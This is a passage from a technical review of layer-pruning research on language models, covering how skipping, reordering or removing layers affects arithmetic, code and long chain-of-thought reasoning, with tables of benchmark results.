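| Reversing the order | x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) |
| Running both in parallel and averaging | x + ½[f(x) + g(x)] |

Skipping middle layers lowered the benchmark scores gradually. Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B lost performance at similar rates when they skipped the same fraction of their layers. Gromov and colleagues likewise found similar MMLU thresholds for the three sizes, although they removed layers from the deeper half of the stack, while Sun and colleagues skipped layers in the centre.

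Sun and colleagues replaced all the middle layers with copies of the centre layer. This hurt performance much more than skipping the middle layers entirely, which suggests that they don't all do the same job.

They traced the failure using a stretch of five layers. When the model skipped these layers, the similarity between the residual stream's vectors from layer to layer followed the same pattern as in the full model. When the model instead ran one layer five times in their place, the vectors drifted apart, and their variance rose very sharply in the last two layers. Repeating a layer can push the vectors in nearly the same direction each time, until they are unlike any that the later layers were trained on. The middle layers therefore seem to take in and produce the same kind of vector but change it in different ways.

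Reordering layers did less harm than repeating them. Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in reverse and in random orders, and scores again fell gradually. Random orders, which leave many pairs of layers in their original sequence, did better than exact reversal, which leaves none.

In the parallel arrangement, every middle layer receives the same input, and the model averages their outputs. Scores again declined gradually on most benchmarks but fell sharply on GSM8K. Averaging also weakens each layer's contribution. With ten layers in parallel, the residual stream receives one tenth of their sum, so running many layers in parallel is not very different from skipping them. Passing the average through the same parallel layers several times improved the results.

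Several additional tests show how far these findings extend:

- Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order, although Belrose and colleagues had found that removing almost any one of its layers barely affected its predictions.
- BERT-large, a model that reads whole sentences, also tolerated rearrangement. With repeated parallel passes, it sometimes scored higher than the intact model. Its tests covered tasks such as detecting paraphrases and judging sentiment, none of them mathematical.
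- Running layers of Llama-2-7B two or three times in a row did not raise its scores above those of the normal model, so extra passes through the same weights didn't give it extra reasoning ability.
- Training Llama-2-7B on ARC questions after skipping layers helped when less than 30% of the layers were missing. Beyond that, it made the model worse. In the experiments by Gromov and colleagues, healing moved the MMLU threshold to slightly larger removal fractions, but they trained on general web text and changed far fewer weights.

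Layers that don't wait for each other's output can run at the same time, which makes the model faster. Sun and colleagues estimate that Llama-2-7B would need about half the usual time per token if it ran everything but the first and last eight or so layers in parallel. *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* (González, 2025) describes a milder version that runs some layers in pairs, so that only the later layer in each pair has to work without the earlier layer's output. This version generates about 1.2 times as many tokens per second and keeps 95% to 99% of the original accuracy without retraining.

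### Why order matters more for arithmetic

Sun and colleagues conclude that the order of layers matters more for mathematics and reasoning than for what they call semantic tasks. The table of outputs suggests why. In the normal order, g receives x + f(x). In parallel, it receives only x, and its contribution changes by

g(x + f(x)) − g(x).

This difference is zero if g does not use what f added. Suppose a text mentions Paris, and one layer adds the information that Paris is a city while another adds that it is in France. Neither layer uses the other's result, so the sum is the same in either order.

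Suppose a model has to work out (2 + 3) × 4 without writing any intermediate steps. One layer adds 2 and 3, and a later one multiplies the result by 4. If the multiplying layer runs first, it has no 5 to multiply, and no later layer turns the 5 into 20. Real layers don't divide a calculation so neatly, but any computation in which one step uses the result of another can fail in the same way. Skipping a layer is at least as harmful, because its step never takes place.

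A model can avoid part of the problem by writing out its solution. Once it has written the 5, every layer can use it to compute the next token, so the order of the two operations no longer depends on the order of the layers. The weakness remains for anything the model must compute between written tokens, including the individual sums.

One of the GSM8K answers that Sun and colleagues reproduce fits this explanation. The problem is to find the total cost of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes, at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair. Sun and colleagues compared the normal Llama-2-7B with a version that ran up to five layers near the middle of the stack in parallel.

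| Step | Normal model | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|
| 16.50 × 3 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| 22.50 × 3 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
| 42 × 3 | 126 | 142 |
| Total | 243 | 192.50 |

The parallel version used the right operations in the right order but got every result wrong. The three products are close to the correct values, as if the model could still estimate their size but not compute their exact digits. The final sum is a separate error, because the three wrong products add up to 263, not the 192.50 the model gave.

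In this single example, the model could still plan a solution and write it in the usual form, but it failed at the arithmetic. A GSM8K score combines these two abilities. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* later found that removing layers harms simple arithmetic even when only the first token of the answer is scored.

GSM8K's answer format could exaggerate the contrast with the other tests, because it was the only one of the five that required a long written answer, and the model had to generate every token of that answer with its layers rearranged. If a solution contains 30 tokens that must be right, and the damaged model gets each of them right 98% of the time, it solves about 55% of the problems. It would score 98% on a test that needs only one such token. ARC, which Sun and colleagues also count as a reasoning test, avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice,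 and its scores still fell more steeply than those on the semantic tasks under most of the rearrangements.

However, the two papers disagree about whether HellaSwag tests reasoning. Gromov and colleagues classify it as a reasoning test and cite the early drop in its scores as evidence for their first hypothesis. Sun and colleagues cite its relative robustness as evidence for their own hypothesis, because they classify it as a semantic test. The results are compatible, since one experiment deleted layers and the other mostly rearranged them, but HellaSwag can't support a general claim about reasoning across both papers. GSM8K is the only test that both papers count as reasoning and both found to be fragile.

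## 2025: removing one layer at a time

Removing a block of layers shows only their combined effect. If removing ten neighbouring layers lowers a model's GSM8K score by 60 points, the drop may come from all ten or almost entirely from one. Removing one layer at a time helps to tell these cases apart. Plotting the drop in score against the position of the removed layer gives a damage profile. A spike in the profile marks a critical layer for that task, meaning one whose removal sharply lowers the score.

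The first profiles had few spikes beyond the earliest layers. Belrose and colleagues had found that only the first layer of Pythia 6.9B was crucial for predicting text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and their models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few early "cornerstone" layers. Removing one of them can reduce a model to near-random guessing on many tasks, while removing most other layers lowers performance only slightly. In 2025, researchers profiled mathematics and factual recall separately, and the mathematics profiles had spikes at much deeper layers.

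### The layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested two families of open models, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers and Qwen-2.5-7B with 28. They used four variants of each:

- the base model, trained only to predict text
- an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests
- a distilled model, trained further on the output of a stronger reasoning model
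- a model trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check

The models wrote answers to 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH500 and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. A score near 80% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the models chose their tokens partly at random, so small bumps in a profile are weak evidence of a real effect.

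The drops on mathematics were far larger. In Qwen, removing layer 23 did the most damage, and removing its neighbours did some. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60% to 80% relative to the full model, and the same layers were critical at all five difficulty levels of MATH500 and in all seven subject categories. On TriviaQA, the most damaging single removal lowered accuracy by only 10% to 30%.

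Nepal and colleagues also report that Qwen can't write coherent text without layer 1, and that Llama can't if either of its first two layers is removed. A model in that state would fail TriviaQA too, so the contrast between mathematics and recall must apply only to later layers.

Removing a critical layer deeper in the stack left the models fluent. One sample problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes (the answer is five). Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly worked out a rate of 0.4 pages a minute, but then divided 120 by 0.4 to get 2,400 instead of 300, and converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40. Without layer 15, the Llama base model divided 20 by 8 to get 4 instead of 2.5, and later converted 480 minutes into 96 hours instead of 8. Both models chose sensible steps but made arithmetic errors, as Llama-2-7B did when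 some of its middle layers ran in parallel.

Nepal and colleagues also removed the attention and MLP parts of a layer separately in the instruction-tuned models. Critical layers differed in which part mattered, even within one model. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both parts contributed to the damage. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP part did about as much harm as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention part did almost no harm.

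### Why factual recall has no spike

Some of the contrast may come from the marking. A program marked a TriviaQA response correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, while one wrong digit can ruin a GSM8K solution. Response length is a less convincing explanation, because the distilled models were prompted to think before answering on TriviaQA as well as on mathematics, and they had no critical layer for trivia either. However, as with MMLU, the answer may not depend on what the model has written beforehand.

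A flat profile may also occur when factual recall depends on a region of the stack but not on any one layer in it, since several layers may be able to supply the same fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking the MLP parts of early layers substantially reduced factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, while blocking the attention parts of early layers did so in most Qwen models.

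In mathematics too, removing one layer at a time can miss work that several layers share. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines cases in which a model writes the wrong sign, such as a plus for a minus, and measures how far the wrong sign's logit exceeds the correct sign's. In four of the five models, removing any single MLP part lowered this lead by at most 0.63. Removing a selected set of MLP parts together lowered it by 0.9 to 7.1 in three of the five models. The absence of a spike is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't need a layer, though a spike is good evidence that it does.

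### What a zeroed layer passes on

Nepal and colleagues removed a layer by setting all the weights of its attention and MLP parts to zero. They give the output of such a layer as

h(l) = LayerNorm(h(l−1)),

where h(l−1) is the stream that enters the layer and LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size. This equation doesn't fit Llama or Qwen, which rescale only the copies of the stream that enter the two parts. With zero weights, both parts return zero, so the layer passes on its input, x, unchanged.

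The caption of the paper's diagram is consistent with this, since it describes the zeroed layer as nullified by the skip connection, which carries x past both parts. The published equation would suit an older design that rescales the stream itself after each part.

The difference matters because rescaling would cause damage beyond the loss of the layer's contribution. If rescaling reduced the stream's length from 100 to 10, later layers would still add vectors of their usual size, which would change the stream's direction about ten times as strongly. Zeroing the weights of an ordinary Llama or Qwen model can't cause this rescaling, so the equation is probably an error in the write-up that doesn't affect the results.

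Zeroing has a milder side effect even when the stream passes through unchanged. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that zeroing an attention head changes the length of the stream more than other ways of disabling the head do. One alternative is to replace the head's output with its average over many texts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on five heads of Llama-3.1-8B chosen for their effect on GSM8K. Zeroing them lowered GSM8K performance by 41% and arithmetic performance by 60%, while averaging lowered them by 36% and 55%. Performance on general tasks fell by about 1% with either method. Most of the damage therefore came from losing what these heads computed, though nobody has shown the same for whole layers.

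### The same layers after further training

The layers critical for mathematics were in the same places in all four variants of each family. Nepal and colleagues conclude that these layers acquire their role during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training refines this role without moving it to other layers.

Measurements of smaller components partly support this. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tracks the importance of individual neurons, the units inside MLP parts, through the training of two models, OLMoE and Instella. The first round of training on example answers changed the ranking of neurons by importance somewhat, with median correlations of 0.97 and 0.85 between the rankings before and after. The medians stayed above 0.99 through the later stages, which included training on preferences.

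But a layer can stay critical while its parts change. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that distillation kept all the MLP parts and about two-thirds of the attention heads that a base model had used on competition mathematics, and also brought many new heads into use. Switching off some of the new heads lowered the AIME24 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, or about one problem in 30. Removing a whole layer measures only the combined effect of its old and new heads, so finding the critical layers in the same positions doesn't rule out new components inside them.

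One reason the positions stay fixed may be that further training mostly alters other layers. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared how much loss rises when each layer is removed with how much fine-tuning changes that layer. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, removing layers near the start did the most harm, while fine-tuning changed layers near the end the most. In Qwen3-8B, the harm peaked sharply at layer 0. However, loss is a broader measure than mathematics, and it doesn't have the deep spikes that Nepal and colleagues found.

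### An exploratory look inside the stack

To find out what the critical layers do, Nepal and colleagues examined how the model groups tokens. They sorted the residual stream's vectors after layer 0 into 50 clusters of similar vectors, did the same after every later layer, and compared each grouping with the first. Their measure, normalized mutual information, is 1 if the two groupings are identical and 0 if one gives no information about the other:

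NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / [½(H(C) + H(D))].

H is the entropy of a grouping, meaning the uncertainty about which cluster a random token belongs to. I is the mutual information between two groupings, meaning how much knowing a token's cluster in one reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in the other.

The mathematics score fell sharply at the critical layers, which lie between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. The TriviaQA score hardly fell. Nepal and colleagues suggest that early layers group tokens by type, with numbers in some clusters and operators in others, and that the critical layers relate tokens of different types, as a calculation requires.

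They call the analysis exploratory and intended only to generate a hypothesis. It used one long prompt for each task, containing 14 solved problems for mathematics and 20 questions with answers for trivia, and the models generated no text. The trivia prompt contains fewer distinct tokens, which alone could keep the groupings stable. The score compares every layer with layer 0, so a low value means the grouping has changed by that layer, and only a steep fall suggests that it changed at that layer. Each range covers six layers, which is too wide to explain why layer 23 in particular matters so much.

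### Profiles for more tasks

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues plotted damage profiles for a wider range of tests. These included key-value retrieval, in which the model must find the value that belongs to a given key, and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems.

| Test | Model | Scoring | Where removal does harm | Largest drop (points) |
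|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Earliest layers | 30 |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | First few layers | 80 |
| MathQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early and middle layers | 6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generated answer | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any single layer other than the earliest ones barely changed HellaSwag scores or key-value retrieval. The HellaSwag result looks inconsistent with that of Gromov and colleagues, whose scores fell as soon as they removed layers. The models differ, but losses too small to notice for one layer could also add up when a whole block is removed.

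The layers that matter for retrieval differ between models. LLaMA-1 7B, an older model, also lost accuracy when Song and colleagues removed layer 8 or layer 10. Removing a single attention head from layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to five points.

MathQA had a broader profile than HellaSwag but no spike like those on GSM8K, even though MathQA and GSM8K both consist of word problems. This difference is a reason for caution about "mathematics layers". The two profiles come from different models and different scoring methods, and Song and colleagues found on MMLU that scoring written answers reveals damage from removing middle and deep layers that likelihood scoring misses. The drops on MathQA may also be small because the full model scored only slightly above chance.

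The GSM8K profile for Qwen3-8B was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Two of the three layers that Song and colleagues single out may serve functions that aren't specific to reasoning.

Layer 6 also marks a boundary on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that is a harder version of MMLU. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) removed every possible contiguous block of layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on six of the exam's subjects. Accuracy collapsed when the removed block included layers from both before and after layer 6, and also when such a block was run twice. Removing layers beyond 25 had little effect on accuracy, so most of the deep layers the model could do without on this exam come after Song and colleagues' layer 23.

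Layer 35 is the last of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Men and colleagues had found that the last layer of Llama-2-7B works as part of the output step, so removing layer 35 may impair the model's ability to write any answer. Song and colleagues instead describe "reasoning heads" in this layer, because removing certain individual heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most others had little effect.

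A large drop in accuracy after removing one head is hard to interpret without removing other heads for comparison. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one selected head reduced GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4% in a 7B model. But the researchers also tried three randomly chosen early heads in the same model, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by 45 points. They drew no conclusion from the test, partly because they hadn't separated lost reasoning from failures to follow the expected format. The same doubts apply to the heads in layer 35, since removing random heads might also cause a large drop, and the drop might partly reflect formatting failures.

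### Code and summaries

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, by the same five researchers as the study of Llama and Qwen, extends single-layer removal to programming and summarizing. It uses the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and adds Mistral-7B.

Removing certain layers caused sharp drops on both GSM8K and HumanEval+, but the positions of these layers varied with the model and the task. Removing some other layers had little effect, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. XSum scores stayed fairly stable unless the removal made the generated text break down.

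XSum summaries are also written answers of many tokens, so they should have gotten worse too if losing one layer simply made writing harder. Unlike calculations and programs, summaries can contain a small error, such as one odd word, and still score well.

The researchers also checked whether repetitive text could explain the failures. They counted repeated sequences of four tokens and measured how much a model's responses resembled one another. Removing layer 2 of Qwen increased repetition and lowered task scores, but the text remained mostly normal near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama. With layer 24 removed, Mistral answered correctly and then kept generating unnecessary text, which raised the repetition measures without lowering its scores.

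Layer 23 of Qwen, the critical layer for mathematics, also matters for code. Without it, the model wrote many more programs with unbalanced brackets. One program from a pruned model opens an index with a square bracket and closes it with a round one, so it can't run. The layer must therefore be useful beyond arithmetic, perhaps in any task where one wrong token spoils the result.

Shrestha and colleagues call their single-layer tests "diagnostic rather than predictive" because the effects of several removals don't simply add up. XSum scores, for example, survived most single removals, but not the loss of nine layers in the 7B models that Men and colleagues tested. Shrestha and colleagues also tried choosing layers greedily, removing the least harmful one and then retesting all the others. After further training, this worked better than standard rankings for Qwen but gave no consistent advantage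 for Llama or Mistral.

### Where the critical layers lie

Layer numbers are hard to compare between models of different depths. Dividing each layer's number by the last layer's number puts them on a common scale, from 0% for the first layer to 100% for the last.

| Model | Layers | Critical layers for written mathematics | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 and 18 | 48% and 58% |
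| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6, 23 and 35 | 17%, 66% and 100% |

The table assumes that numbering starts at 0. If a paper starts at 1, its positions shift down by three or four percentage points.

Three of the six layers lie between 48% and 66% of the model's depth, and only two lie beyond 80%. One of those two is a final layer that probably has a role in output. Qwen-2.5-7B's layer 23 is the clearest case of a deep critical layer, but Llama-3.1-8B has nothing comparable. The claim that deep layers do the reasoning is too simple for these models. The positions of these layers also vary too much to be predicted from depth alone, even between two generations of Qwen.

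Some of Song and colleagues' results don't fit their summary. They write in the abstract that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, and in the conclusion that it relies on middle and deep ones. But when they tested Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts, removing shallow and middle layers hurt both models most, with drops of 60 points or more. They write of this result that reasoning depends mainly on shallow to middle layers and that deeper layers help stabilize it, but in the next subsection they place the distilled model's reasoning in middle and deep layers.

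The evidence from individual heads doesn't establish the importance of the deep layers. In the distilled model, removing the most important head lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so chance alone could produce a difference of 0.8 points, especially when it is the largest among 32 heads. Another experiment suggests that the early layers are important. When Song and colleagues progressively replaced the distilled model's weights with those of the original Llama, accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few layers were replaced.

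These positions also affect how soon a block cut reaches a critical layer. The simpler rule that Gromov and colleagues tried keeps the final layer and deletes backward from the one before it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it would delete layers 26, 25 and 24, then the critical layer 23. In Llama-3.1-8B, it would not reach the critical layer 18 until the thirteenth deletion. If Llama's arithmetic failed before then, the cause would have to be the combined loss of layers that each seem dispensable on their own.

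## Late 2025: long reasoning breaks after one to three layers

Solving a GSM8K problem takes only a few calculations, but reasoning models are trained to work through much longer solutions before they answer, often writing thousands of tokens as they try an approach, check it and start again. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of removing layers from two such models. Removing one to three layers made accuracy on competition problems collapse, while MMLU accuracy declined only gradually.

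### Longer thinking and more attempts

The experiments measure test-time scaling, which improves a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, without changing its weights. Sequential scaling lets the model generate more reasoning tokens, while parallel scaling gives it several independent attempts at the same problem.

The measure for parallel scaling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

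pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 20%, pass@8 is 83%, but if p is 1%, even pass@32 is only 28%. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely at higher k. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50% however many attempts it gets, while a model with a 50% chance on every problem reaches 99.6% after eight attempts. In practice, someone still has to pick out the correct attempt.

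### Which layers went

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B, which has 28. s1.1-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. They used MATH500, AIME24 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They varied the thinking budget from 512 to 8,192 tokens and k from 1 to 32. Another language model marked the answers, so that correct answers in an unusual format would still count.

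They shortened the models in three ways, without further training:

| Method | How it works | Layers, Qwen3-8B | Layers, s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | Deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence | 20, 17, 21 | 16, 17 |
| Reverse order | Keeps the final layer and deletes backward from the one before it | 34, 33, 32 | 26, 25 |
| LaCo | Merges similar neighbouring layers | 34, 33, 29 | 22, 18 |

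LaCo replaces layer l and the m layers after it with one layer, whose weights are

θ* = θ(l) + [θ(l+1) − θ(l)] + … + [θ(l+m) − θ(l)].

If m is 1, this reduces to θ(l+1), so merging two layers amounts to deleting the earlier one.

None of the layers in the table were critical in the earlier damage profiles of Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Any damage to long reasoning must therefore come from removing layers that had seemed less important for shorter mathematics problems, although layer 22 is next to a critical one.

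In Qwen3-8B, the layers removed by ShortGPT depend on the text used to measure Block Influence. Layers 20, 17 and 21 ranked first for removal with book excerpts, while layers 2, 3 and 1 ranked first with MATH500 and AIME24 problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the text made little difference, and deep layers came first every time. Gromov and colleagues had left open whether measuring on other texts would lead to better choices. Wang and colleagues give no scores for models pruned by the mathematics rankings, so their results don't show whether those choices are better. Removing early layers would be risky, since Qwen-2.5-7B couldn't write coherent text without layer 1.

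An appendix to the paper describes high Block Influence as the sign of a dispensable layer, when the sign is actually low Block Influence. The error seems limited to the description, because the Llama ranking starts with layers in the same deep region that Men and colleagues removed from Llama 2.

### One, two and three missing layers

When layers were selected with ShortGPT's method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24 fell sharply after one layer was removed and was close to zero at 10% of layers, or between three and four. In the older Qwen models that Gromov and colleagues tested, MMLU accuracy held until about 20% of layers were removed.

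AIME24 differs from MMLU in difficulty and answer format as well as reasoning length, but it depends unusually heavily on long reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of intact models with meaningless filler. Four models lost 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME24, which left it at about zero.

The results for different thinking budgets are less dramatic than the paper's headline. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still improved as it thought for longer, and on GPQA Diamond it came close to the full model or slightly exceeded it. Its scores dropped sharply only after it lost two or three layers, and longer thinking then helped little. The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile. Losing one layer harmed it substantially, and with two missing, its scores stayed flat or fell as the budget grew.

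An appendix gives exact AIME24 scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three methods of removal:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | One layer missing | Two layers missing |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 1,024 | 31.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 4,096 | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

Removing a second layer lowered accuracy by about 30 points at the largest thinking budget. With two layers missing, the model still gained 7 points between the smallest and largest budgets, compared with 10 points with one missing. In these averages, the second deletion lowered accuracy at every budget far more than it reduced the benefit of thinking longer.

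A score of 35% with only 512 thinking tokens is surprisingly high for a test on which Qwen3-32B scores about zero without its reasoning. The budget may not have limited the reasoning as strictly as intended. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that an early version of the model wrote longer final answers when its thinking phase was shortened, and sometimes kept thinking after the cut-off. If Qwen3-8B does the same, it reasoned for longer than the small budgets allowed, and the curves understate how much it gains from thinking.

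Wang and colleagues report pass@k for Qwen3-8B on AIME24. The full model does well on its first attempt, so further attempts add little. The pruned models gain from more attempts, but those missing two or more layers remain far below the full model. By the formula, if pruning had lowered the success rate on every problem to 15%, pass@32 would still be 99%. A large gap after 32 attempts therefore means the success rate on some problems has fallen to a few percent or less.

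Finally, the researchers removed each layer of both models in turn and tested them on AIME24. Almost every removal hurt performance, many of them substantially, whereas Nepal and colleagues had found large effects from only a few layers on GSM8K and MATH500. Harder problems may depend on more of the layers, or small losses that don't show in a short solution may add up in a long one. However, AIME24 has only 30 problems, which makes it a poor test for ranking layers.

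### Loops and repeated doubts

Many of the pruned models' responses got stuck repeating the same text. Wang and colleagues count a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appears in it at least ten times. The fractions they report are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each is based on one response to each of the 30 AIME24 problems.

| Model | Full model | ShortGPT, 1 and 2 layers | Reverse order, 1 and 2 layers | LaCo, 1 and 2 layers |
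|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 30% | 83%, 87% | 97%, 63% | 77%, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 40%, 100% | 53%, 87% | 3%, 10% |

In one example, s1.1-7B with one layer removed was asked for the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some whole number n, and then for the smallest m such that p² divides m⁴ + 1. The model correctly found that p is 17, so m⁴ + 1 must be divisible by 289. It tried m = 1 to 8 and found that 8⁴ + 1 = 4,097 is divisible by 17 but not by 289. Adding multiples of 17 to 8 would have led to the answer, 110. Instead, the model tried 17 itself and then repeated that 17 divides 83,521 − 17, which is true but doesn't help, until it ran out of tokens.

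In other responses, the wording changes but the reasoning repeats. A MATH500 problem asks for how many whole numbers k from −500 to 500 the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. The pruned model found k = 8, then returned repeatedly to the negative values without resolving them. Every negative k gives exactly one solution, so the answer is 501, although Wang and colleagues call these cases invalid.

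Looping can't fully explain the lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B with two layers merged by LaCo looped no more often than the intact model, but it solved at most five of the 30 AIME24 problems, even after some fine-tuning. Looping may also be a result of failure, since a model that can't generate the next step may repeat earlier text. Even the intact s1.1-7B looped in 30% of its responses.

The evidence for less varied reasoning is mixed. Self-BLEU measures how closely each sentence of a text resembles the others, so a higher value means less variety. Removing layers chosen by ShortGPT raised it from 0.69 to between 0.81 and 0.96. Removing layers in reverse order lowered it, to as little as 0.44, although most of those responses looped. Self-BLEU rose in six of the 12 pruned versions and fell in the other six.

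Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini count three behaviors in s1.1-7B's AIME24 responses, after filtering out repetitions. With one layer removed by ShortGPT, the model checked its work 0.9 times per response, down from 2.2. It went back to revise a step 0.7 times, down from 2.1, and set 2.4 smaller goals, down from 5.0. These counts are hard to interpret because a response that consists mostly of a loop has little text left after filtering in which the model could check anything.

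Experiments that zeroed individual weights instead of removing whole layers suggest that a looping model may already have found the answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in every layer of several reasoning models. On the harder MATH-500 problems that one 7B model had solved when intact, zeroing 60% of its weights instead of 50% raised the share of responses that never finished from 4% to 17%, but the share that finished with a wrong answer only from 4.5% to 5.4%. In 41% of the unfinished responses to MATH-500 problems, the correct answer had already appeared, typically about an eighth of the way through. Raising the response limit from about 16,000 tokens to 65,000 let more responses finish on another contest, AIME25, but hardly improved accuracy.

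Nguyen and colleagues then had the damaged model read the intact model's solutions. Where the intact model had stopped thinking, the damaged model gave the end-of-thinking marker a probability above 90%. It could recognize a finished solution but often failed to end its own. With 70% of the weights zeroed, the marker's probability fell to about 4%. The two mathematics examples from Wang and colleagues look different, because in both the model got stuck before reaching the right answer. These few examples don't show how common each failure is after layer removal.

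### Changing how the model picks tokens

If loops were only a matter of picking the same tokens too often, a different rule for picking them might help. Wang and colleagues tried three adjustments on the pruned versions of Qwen3-8B:

- Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common.
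- A repetition penalty makes any token that has already appeared less likely. A value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- A frequency penalty lowers a token's logit by a fixed amount for each time it has appeared.

The table shows AIME24 accuracy with 8,192 thinking tokens.

| Setting | One layer missing | Two layers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 36.3% | 8.5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 48.2% | 12.2% |
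| Temperature 1 (standard) | 44.8% | 14.8% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 22.6% | 1.5% |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| Repetition penalty 1.5 | 12.2% | 0% |
| Frequency penalty 0.1 | 15.6% | 4.4% |

None of the changes tested brought a real improvement. With one layer removed, the standard setting scored 44.8%, 47.8% and 43.3% in the three sets of runs, so the apparent gain at a temperature of 0.7 is within the variation between runs.

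Wang and colleagues take the failure of these adjustments as a sign of deeper damage. This is reasonable for temperature, but the penalties are a weaker test because a long mathematical solution has to repeat the same digits, variables and equals signs hundreds of times. With a frequency penalty of 0.1, a token that has appeared 50 times loses 5 from its logit, which makes it about 150 times less likely relative to a token that hasn't appeared. This would probably ruin an intact model's solutions too, but the experiment included only pruned models.

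### Larger models

*E³-Pruner* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) removed layers from Qwen3-32B and from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the MLP part of most layers consists of many separate networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The method learns which layers to drop while it trains the model, then trains the shortened model to match the full model's token probabilities. The two stages use 500 million tokens in total.

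| Test | Qwen3-32B: full | One-eighth removed | One-quarter removed | DeepSeek-R1: full | 8 layers removed | 16 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 95.2 |
| AIME24 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 71.7 | 77.9 | 76.3 | 65.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.7 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 79.8 |

AIME24 scores fell by 8 points in Qwen3-32B and 12 in DeepSeek-R1, although Yuan and colleagues emphasize the loss of less than one point on MATH-500. Long reasoning suffered more than knowledge in DeepSeek-R1, but the two suffered about equally in Qwen3-32B. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. After correcting for guessing, Qwen3-32B without a quarter of its layers kept about 90% of its score on both MMLU-Pro and AIME24, while DeepSeek-R1 without 16 layers kept 96% on MMLU-Pro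 and 84% on AIME24.

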